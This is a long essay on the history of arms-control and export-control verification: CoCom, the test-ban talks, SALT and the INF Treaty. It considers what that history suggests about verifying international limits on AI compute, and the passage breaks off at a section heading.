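# CoCom, IAEA Safeguards and the Problem of Verifying AI Compute

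## What a verifier can and cannot observe

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. From 1949 onwards, governments tried to limit several dangerous technologies, and they nearly always did so by controlling or counting physical things. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal Western body that lasted until 1994, agreed on which machine tools, computers and other goods its members would withhold from communist states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos. Many researchers now propose to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) similarly, through the chips and data centres used to produce it.

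Whether the older methods would work for AI depends on what an outsider can observe, and one common view is that they would work badly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable exists for detecting the harm an AI system might do before it does it. The general claim is that AI is hidden in a way that the dangerous technologies of the Cold War were not. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) defend nearly the opposite view in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, but that computing hardware is tangible and therefore the easiest AI input to regulate.

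The contrast between easily observed technology in the past and hidden AI compute today seems overstated. CoCom had no inspectors of its own, and the IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Even missiles could be hard to tell apart. According to the same 2026 paper, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Today, anyone with commercial satellite images can find the largest AI data centres.

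### Deny, inspect or count

Discussions of this history often run together three kinds of regime, and they demand different things of an observer.

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge out of a country, so that governments can deny them to some buyers. Officials examine the buyer and the stated use before the goods cross the border, but may have little to observe afterwards. Unusually, the obligation in a multilateral export-control group falls on the seller and not the buyer. As the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, the state that breaks the deal is the one that sold the technology.

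Under safeguards, a state may have an item, and a verifier uses inspections, records and measurements to check that the state uses it only as permitted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, left countries free to produce the material used to make bombs, so long as they let the IAEA verify that their purposes were peaceful. Inspectors look for diversion, the movement of a declared item to a forbidden user or use, and they need access to the plant for as long as it runs.

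Arms limitation caps the number of weapons, such as missiles or warships, that each side may have, and each side counts what the other has. Intent hardly matters, since a missile in a silo counts against the total whether or not anyone means to fire it. Under the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s, the superpowers counted each other's weapons using "national technical means", meaning their own satellites, radars and sensors.

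Proposals for AI borrow from export control, safeguards and arms limitation. The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. Inspections of declared data centres would be a form of safeguards, and a ceiling on the computing power a country may own would be arms limitation. Success with one of these methods is weak evidence that another would work. A perfect count of chips would be enough to enforce a ceiling, but it would not show whether any of those chips had trained a forbidden model.

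### What AI compute is

Compute, the computing power used for AI, comes from AI chips, which are built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The best-known type is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers of the most capable models connect thousands of these chips with fast networking equipment so that they work as a single machine, and house them in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. They estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. Many users don't own AI chips but rent time on a cloud company's, sending their instructions over a network, sometimes from another country.

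Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, and inference means running the finished model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number it performs per second. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. They put an H100's peak speed at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and assume that a training run achieves 30% of it. On those figures, the 20,000-chip cluster would need 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴), or about 3.4 million seconds, which is 39 days. Half as many chips could do the same work in 78 days, so the size of a training run does not determine the size of the building. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, although companies with millions of users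 use more compute on inference overall than on training. The weights are stored as a file, which can be copied like any other.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology that armies use has some civilian relative, so we learn little from the fact that AI is dual-use (having both civilian and military uses). Vaynman and Volpe ask which features of a dual-use technology make agreements about it hard to verify. They start from the trade-off that an agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without exposing the other side's secrets.

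Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether engineers develop them along separate paths, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the civilian economy and the armed forces, and it tends to rise as the cost per unit falls. Integration matters because an inspector checking one technology also sees what is around it. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to check a limit on battleships also sees every other vessel there.

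| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Close inspection is risky but seldom necessary (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones after 2006, space technology after 1970) |

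Verification is hardest in the dead zone, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike. The verifier has to inspect more closely to tell those uses apart, but because the technology is so widespread, closer inspection also reveals more about the host's other activities. Nuclear technology avoids this problem because it is confined to a few specialized uses. A foreign inspector inside an enrichment plant learns a good deal about enrichment and next to nothing about the host's tanks.

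A technology can also move from one cell of the table to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had located the main Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and pads as the missile force, so finding a site did not show what it was for. Washington asked for inspections, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles had gone into hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites above ground. The United States then stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars attribute this change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the difference to the rockets and their launch sites. That seems a fair point, though a verifier would still need satellites to see the silos.

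Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained no verification provisions, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also be used to wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement.

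The dataset behind the theory covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. This pattern is only suggestive, because the same two researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, five cases are few, and one of the five is the motor vehicle, which states never seriously considered limiting. Vaynman and Volpe also disclaim the view that technology determines whether states cooperate.

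Computers are not among the 24, since the dataset leaves out components and means of production. In a quick coding in their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe put both semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They caution that counting such cases would overstate their result, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, and add that no international agreement has ever limited them. That is true of agreements between rivals, but CoCom's members agreed for decades, as sellers, on which computers to keep from communist states.

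The article concludes that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". It bases this on military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in source code that governments are reluctant to let anyone read. It is much less clear that the argument applies to the chips and buildings used to run that code.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case on those chips and buildings. Compute is detectable, they argue, because training a leading model takes a very large number of chips in a facility that can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a major power connection. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is much harder to stop people from using an algorithm once it has been published, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is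 also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent.

The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes much the same bottlenecks two years later and adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Sastry and colleagues compare compute, data, algorithms and talent, and only compute scores high on all four properties.

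They acknowledge that an operator might conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it. They think that monitoring workloads with the techniques available in 2024 would probably be too intrusive for states to accept from one another.

They also compare compute with uranium, but the two differ in ways that matter for verification. Centrifuges enrich uranium, and inspectors can measure what went in and what came out. A chip corresponds to the centrifuge, and the data it processes corresponds to the uranium. Data leaves no residue to weigh, and the same chip can do a different job the next day. Chips are also harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

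### Four questions

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from two meanings of "visible". Distinguishability concerns how a thing is used, while detectability in Sastry and colleagues' sense mostly concerns whether it exists. A data centre can be obvious to an observer who has no way to tell what it is used for. It helps to ask four separate questions about any facility, whether it is a data centre, a missile silo or an enrichment plant.

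A verifier can often easily tell whether a large AI facility exists. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

*How much capacity does it have?* A verifier can estimate capacity from outside by looking at power supply and cooling, and sales records help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined government could presumably locate more.

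Determining what an operator uses a facility for was already the hard question in the nuclear case. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Inspections are harder to design for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) observes that nuclear inspectors have never had to establish compliance from limited access to source code, hardware or models. From outside, power draw, heat and network traffic provide only "some clues", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft treaty would therefore also let inspectors cap the speed or memory bandwidth of chips, so that permitted inference looks different from forbidden training. The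 caps would deliberately create the kind of visible difference that rockets acquired by accident. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a cluster, against which the operator must later account for its declared work. The proposal expressly does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere, which belong to the question of existence.

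An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen because some of it is missing, but it can't reveal that a thief or an insider has copied a model's weights, because the original and all the chips are still there. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant failure of the nuclear analogy. A bomb design has often proved useless to people without the material and skill to build the bomb, whereas a model's weights already contain the result of all the computation used to produce them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a few dozen chips, far too few for a satellite to detect.

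## CoCom and the control of goods at the border, 1949–1994

For 44 years, CoCom coordinated the licensing of exports such as machine tools and computers among the main Western industrial countries. Each machine had a maker, a buyer and a delivery address, and customs officers could ask for its licence at the border. CoCom's members learned a good deal about each sale they considered, but they seldom knew what the buyer did with the machine afterwards.

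### Lists, vetoes and licences

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubts that they ever wrote their agreement down. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17 members.

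No treaty obliged these countries to attend meetings or follow the decisions. CoCom could not punish anyone, and in the 1980s it had a staff of 14. At first the pressure to comply came from Washington. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but the United States never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and by 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought American leverage had gone. The members stayed because they still found CoCom useful.

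They agreed on three lists. One covered munitions, one covered nuclear materials and equipment, and an industrial list covered dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Members rarely argued about tanks or reactors, so most of the work concerned the industrial list, which had three grades:

- *International List I*: members would not sell these goods to communist countries unless CoCom granted an exception.
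- *International List II*: members could sell these goods up to a fixed quantity or value.
- *International List III*: members could sell these goods freely, but the exporting government had to keep watch on their use and report the sale to CoCom.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. In 1976 it had 149 items. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the list included typewriters in its early years.

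Each government then wrote the lists into its own law and issued its own licences. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 chapter from the US National Academies, describes the American procedure. An exporter looked up the product in a control list of 128 pages and 240 entries. Some entries gave figures that an engineer could check against a data sheet, such as a peak power above 20 megawatts for one type of electrical pulse generator. For computers, officials came to rely on speed thresholds. Other entries were deliberate catch-alls. If the product needed an individual licence, the exporter applied to the Commerce Department, where officials considered the technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The exporter gave the carrier a declaration, and customs officers made random checks of outgoing shipments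 under Operation Exodus. A company that knowingly broke the rules risked a fine of $1 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever was greater.

Some governments also asked for an import certificate, a procedure still in American regulations in 2026 (*Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*). The importer's government validates a document stating that the goods will enter its own economy and will not leave again without permission. The exporter's government may also ask for confirmation of delivery, which is evidence that the goods arrived but not of where they were a year later.

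Before an exporter could sell a List I item to a communist country, its government also had to request an exception from CoCom in Paris. Delegates met there once a week and had to decide unanimously, so every member had a veto. Members seldom used it. In 1974 they considered 1,380 requests and rejected 12. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. The United States was the strictest member, but it also submitted about half of all requests, largely because American firms dominated the computer market. Computers made up 63% of the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977.

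The rejection rate was low partly because governments kept many awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments. A member could also overrule its partners by declaring a "national interest exception". An American official counted about 12 of these in 30 years.

### What border control relied on

CoCom depended on there being few sellers. After the Second World War, the United States was the only source of many advanced products. It therefore claimed control over American goods even after their first sale, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American machine had to apply to Washington. Allies accepted this because they had nowhere else to buy and many relied on American aid and protection, according to the National Academies chapter. According to Galeev and Sastry, no other member controlled re-exports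 this way. Sweden and Switzerland, the main alternative suppliers, stayed outside CoCom but usually avoided sales that would have led to a confrontation with it. The American position weakened as Europe and Japan recovered. By the 1980s, American officials also had to consider South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which had no comparable controls.

Border control also depended on officials recognising the goods. They could easily check a large machine with a model number against a licence, but not knowledge. In 1976 a Defense Department panel under J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments argued that the West should worry less about products and more about the know-how to design and manufacture them. American regulations already counted a technical conversation with a foreigner, or a foreign visitor's look around a factory, as an export, though customs officers could hardly check for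 either. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) point out in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it was also easier to separate civilian from military buyers for a product than for the technology behind it.

Buyers of complicated machines needed spare parts, software and advice from the manufacturer. This gave Western governments some control over equipment after it was exported, and the United States licensed spare parts separately. Soviet agencies that smuggled a computer usually lost contact with its manufacturer and often received unreliable documentation. Legal buyers could depend on the manufacturer just as much. The economist Philip Hanson found that managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve to include using both hands, the direction to turn it and the number of turns.

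West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies also watched, for purely commercial reasons, for rivals who were evading the rules. A competitor who had lost a contract would have been an easy source of information, but mainly about who had sold what to whom.

### The embargo on China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, or ChinCom, to run the embargo on China and North Korea. For a time its restrictions were harsher than those on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the "China differential". According to Galeev and Sastry, the gap arose because CoCom was preparing for a long technological competition with another superpower, while ChinCom was punishing China for fighting in Korea.

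Members abolished the differential in 1957, and China then faced the same lists as the Soviet Union. By 1979 some European officials feared a new differential in China's favour. The West Germans thought CoCom might collapse if it did not treat all communist countries equally. They also opposed concessions to countries such as Romania, because goods sold anywhere in Eastern Europe might end up in the Soviet Union. Even so, American rules of the mid-1980s had separate provisions for China that let CoCom countries re-export some American goods there without seeking American approval.

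### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules concerned machines for making ship propellers. A propeller is quieter if its curved blades are shaped very precisely, and a computer-controlled milling machine can cut them that precisely. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan, the trading house Itochu and the Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the Soviet Union with eight such machines and their control systems. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, puts the value of the Japanese equipment at $17 million.

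CoCom's lists clearly prohibited the sale, so the paperwork misdescribed the goods. Galeev and Sastry report that the Norwegian trade ministry listed Norway's part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that the lists did not cover. The suppliers did not route the goods through a third country. Their staff kept updating and adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984, so the Westerners best placed to notice what the machines were making worked for the companies that had broken the rules.

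Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later defended that sale, arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom did not work well anyway. Norwegian police investigating Kongsberg also came across the French toolmaker Forest-Liné, which had sold the Soviet Union milling machines worth tens of millions of dollars for aircraft fuselages and turbine blades. Police later arrested four of its executives.

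Accounts differ on how the Toshiba sale was discovered. Lind and Mastanduno write that in 1987 American intelligence analysts noticed Soviet propellers more advanced than any before, and that an investigation then uncovered the sale. On this account, the evidence came from finished submarines, not from checks on the machines. Merton dates the disclosure to 1982, which is hard to reconcile with deliveries and servicing that continued until 1984.

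The penalties are also in dispute. Galeev and Sastry describe American sanctions on Kongsberg and a complete ban on imports of Toshiba products. Other accounts mention only a move in the House of Representatives to keep Toshiba goods out of American military shops. Merton writes of $30 billion in sanctions, but uses the same figure for the damage the sale supposedly did, so it is probably not a reliable measure of the penalty. By any account the reaction was unusually severe. Galeev and Sastry think this had much to do with American anxiety about Japanese competition and the openness of the sale.

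Toshiba's machines probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but it isn't clear by how much. Lind and Mastanduno claim that NATO's sensors could no longer track submarines with the new propellers. Merton is more doubtful, and points out that the $30 billion estimate rested mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. Neither account gives measurements of noise before and after. Even with them, it would be hard to isolate the effect of Toshiba's machines, because similar French equipment had already reached the Soviet Union.

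### Front companies and third countries

Most illegal purchases were better hidden. A communist government's agents could set up a company in the West that bought goods as an ordinary local customer, or have the goods sent to a neutral country with lighter controls and forwarded from there. In both cases the licensing official saw a Western buyer with a plausible reason to buy, and the breach happened later, when the goods were sent on to the communist country.

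The KGB, the Soviet security service, created a department for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. They bribed customs officials and ran dummy companies. In 1983 one attempt to obtain a VAX, an advanced American computer, used a route through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before American authorities intervened. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, estimated in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. His figure includes information that agents collected openly, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

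East Germany bought embargoed technology through a trading organisation called Kommerzielle Koordinierung (Commercial Coordination), or KoKo. It dated from 1966, and Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, an officer of the secret police, ran it. KoKo operated some 180 front companies in the West and brought in nearly 25 billion Deutschmarks between 1966 and 1989. Its main purpose was to earn hard currency. It sold antiques and weapons, and took West German money for the release of political prisoners. Buying embargoed technology was a sideline, but the rest of the business must have made it easier, since a company with ordinary customers and accounts attracts less suspicion than one that exists only to buy a computer.

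### Licensed goods and later uses

Sales that Western governments approved could also help the Soviet military. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno judge that these probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of ballistic missiles. Western firms also equipped the Kama River truck plant, which their governments regarded as non-strategic, and in 1979 Soviet units drove its trucks into Afghanistan. An inspector at the plant would have found it making trucks, as the licence described.

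CoCom's third grade of control asked exporting governments to watch how buyers used certain goods, and Western suppliers checked some exported computers on site. But for most equipment, governments had to rely on the buyer's word. Galeev and Sastry regard the inability to track goods after they left the factory as one of CoCom's main failures, because it allowed both re-export and false declarations of use.

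### Whether CoCom worked

The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in electronics throughout the Cold War, but it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to the embargo, and even the size of the gap is uncertain. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Using documents from a source inside the KGB's technology department, the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in a 1986 report, the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and judged export controls only "possibly" a factor. The two estimates for the mid-1980s differ by two to five years, as much as the entire lead Mountain estimated in 1978.

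Many scholars put more weight on the Soviet economy. Factory managers risked missing their quotas when they installed new equipment. Merton cites a 1975 survey, made years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines stood idle, and 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Soviet agencies also competed with one another for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry found in the archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all tried to obtain the same IBM computer.

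CoCom must have caused some of this waste, because a factory with a smuggled computer had no training, no reliable manual and no one to telephone when the machine broke down. But this is only part of the explanation, since Soviet managers also struggled with the photocopiers and the chemical plant, which were bought legally.

Merton considers Moscow's persistent lobbying against the embargo perhaps the best indirect evidence that it worked. Soviet leaders found the embargo irritating, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev called many of the remaining bans "utterly ridiculous". But a government that can get round a restriction may still lobby against it because it is humiliating or expensive.

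CoCom's European members did not always restrict trade as tightly as the United States wanted. American businessmen complained that France had sold Poland semiconductor technology that American controls would have blocked. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French firm eventually got the contract. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, call this the low point of CoCom's history. The European governments refused to give way, and the United States backed down. Europeans also suspected the United States of commercial motives, and a 1984 internal memo at the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological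 imperialism".

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite the evasions they describe. Lind and Mastanduno, who study CoCom for its lessons about today's chip controls, think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was narrow, but less well from the 1970s. They also think the Soviet economy ultimately held the country back more than the embargo did, and they quote Hanson's judgement that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military power by delaying its development. Hanson's cautious version seems the most defensible, because the embargo made Western technology slower and more expensive to get, but the Soviet Union still got a great deal of it.

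### The Wassenaar Arrangement

With the Soviet Union gone, CoCom's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. They kept most of their national controls until its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. *Revising export control lists* (2018) treats CoCom as the template for Wassenaar and for the groups that control nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology.

Wassenaar kept the common lists but dropped most of what had given them force. It names no target country, and each government decides for itself whether to license an item on the list. CoCom had required its members to agree before a sale went ahead, so any one government could stop an export. Wassenaar's members exchange information about their exports but cannot veto one another's sales. The arrangement requires unanimity only for collective decisions, such as admitting a member or changing the lists, which means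 a single government can block a new control.

Russia, a member, used this power in 2022 and 2023, when it was under sanctions for invading Ukraine, to block all but minor changes to the lists. Several countries then imposed their own controls: Spain on quantum computers, the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment, and the United States on AI chips. Britain, Canada and others introduced matching rules from 2024, so by 2026 like-minded members were coordinating their newest controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar continues with 42 participating states, which do not include China. Its common list covers the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, but the arrangement does not oblige members to refuse to sell them to China.

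## Counting missiles and nuclear material before 1991

CoCom was an agreement among allies, who could tolerate some cheating by one another. The United States and the Soviet Union could not accept the same risk with limits on their own nuclear weapons, and each wanted a way to check on the other. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons wanted similar assurance about their neighbours' reactors and fuel plants. In both cases, negotiators decided what to limit partly based on what an outsider could count.

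### Seven inspections or three

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public alarm about fallout pushed all three towards a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the negotiations through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret test. Radioactive debris and sound waves from an explosion in the air travel a long way, but an underground explosion mainly shakes the earth, which makes it hard to tell from an earthquake. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and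 how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified a visit.

Those visits became the main obstacle. American negotiators wanted to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, and in the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 inspections a year. The figure came from a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Moscow offered three inspections, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later suggested it might accept two or three. Washington lowered its request to between eight and ten and then, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, to seven in February 1963. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work, but the Soviet government would not go above three.

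Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about verifying limits on AI, describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from seismology, and the record supports his view. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. American worries also rested partly on new data suggesting that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes, but these data later turned out to be misleading. By March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* was arguing that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

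Three or seven visits a year would have shown inspectors little of a country as large as the Soviet Union, but both sides expected them to see more than evidence of nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western governments wanted to bring in spies. In his memoirs, he gave another reason for opposing inspections, which was that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

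According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 2 July 1963 but also stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban. A month later the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which each government could monitor from outside the others' territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind Washington had thought required inspections. The superpowers then moved their testing underground, where it became routine. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons, which many supporters of a comprehensive ban had most wanted to stop.

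### Silos and submarine tubes

Nine years later, in the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the superpowers agreed for the first time to limit their long-range missiles. It was one of two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Neither government would accept inspectors on its territory, so the negotiators chose to count launchers, which satellites could photograph. A launcher was a silo for a land-based missile or a launch tube on a submarine.

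The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building any more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They also limited the United States to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 tubes on 62. Silos can't be moved, so analysts who photographed the same missile field every few weeks could hardly miss a new one. Submarines spend much of their time out of sight, but they have to come into port. The American delegation stressed that the agreement's rule against concealment applied to submarines at their berths and in fitting-out yards, presumably because satellites could count the tubes there.

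Several terms existed mainly to make verification by satellite easier. Each side promised to verify the agreement with its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Neither could enlarge a silo by more than 10–15%, since a much wider silo might hold a much heavier missile. When a new submarine replaced old launchers, the owner had to dismantle or destroy the old ones under agreed procedures. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, reports that crews destroying a silo removed the cables, cut the power, blew up the silo and filled the hole with dirt.

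The negotiators could not solve every problem this way. They never agreed on a definition of a "heavy" missile. The United States also wanted to ban mobile launchers, which can move between photographs, but dropped the proposal to get an agreement. It declared only that it would regard deploying them as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### What the satellites missed

A launcher can hold a missile with one warhead or with ten. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried once it was inside its silo. Lowenthal thinks SALT I limited launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what the two sides were able to monitor. The Soviet Union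 was developing several new missiles within the SALT I limits. According to a Department of Defense history, their combination of heavy payloads, better accuracy and multiple warheads came to threaten America's land-based missiles.

The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified, tried to deal with warheads through counting rules. Engineers have to test a new missile between 20 and 30 times before they can rely on it, according to Harold Brown, the American defence secretary at the time. Each side could use radar and other sensors to follow the other's test flights and count the warheads each missile released. Because nobody could observe how many warheads a missile in a silo carried, the negotiators agreed to assume that it carried the largest number its type had released in a test.

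The counting rule could also overstate the number of warheads deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but said that it deployed the missile with three. Lowenthal calculates that 550 of these missiles would carry 1,650 warheads in reality but be counted as carrying 3,850 under a strict rule. A country whose missiles are each counted as carrying seven warheads has a reason to install all seven. Without such a rule, the two sides would have needed inspectors to examine the missiles repeatedly, since a crew could add warheads after each inspection.

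Stored missiles were the other large gap, because SALT I did not limit how many missiles a country could build and store. Some Soviet missiles, including the SS-18, rose out of the silo before their engines fired, so the silo could be reused. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could reload one. Watching the factories was little help, because an observer outside a plant could see raw materials arriving and shifts changing but could not identify the product without seeing it come out or having someone inside.

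These gaps were tolerable in the 1970s because both arsenals were enormous. Some analysts argued that any cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to upset the balance. Lowenthal points out that this argument weakens as forces shrink. Five hundred hidden warheads matter much more under a limit of 5,000 than under one of 20,000, so deeper cuts need better verification.

### Inspectors under the INF Treaty

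The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections to satellite monitoring. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side had to destroy its stored missiles as well as its launchers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes the method used for this treaty and for later ones on long-range missiles. Each government declared how many of the weapons covered by the treaty it had, of which types and where. The other side then checked the declaration with satellites and inspections, and most of the inspections involved only simple measurements. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so each side could now see what came out of the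 other's factory.

A complete ban made the inspectors' task easier. Inspectors need a reliable total to check a ceiling of 500 missiles, but under a ban a single missile in the wrong place shows a violation. The superpowers also accepted inspections first for intermediate-range missiles, where less was at stake than with long-range forces. According to the same study, verification of the inspected treaties has had no known major failures and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

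### From single reactors to all nuclear material

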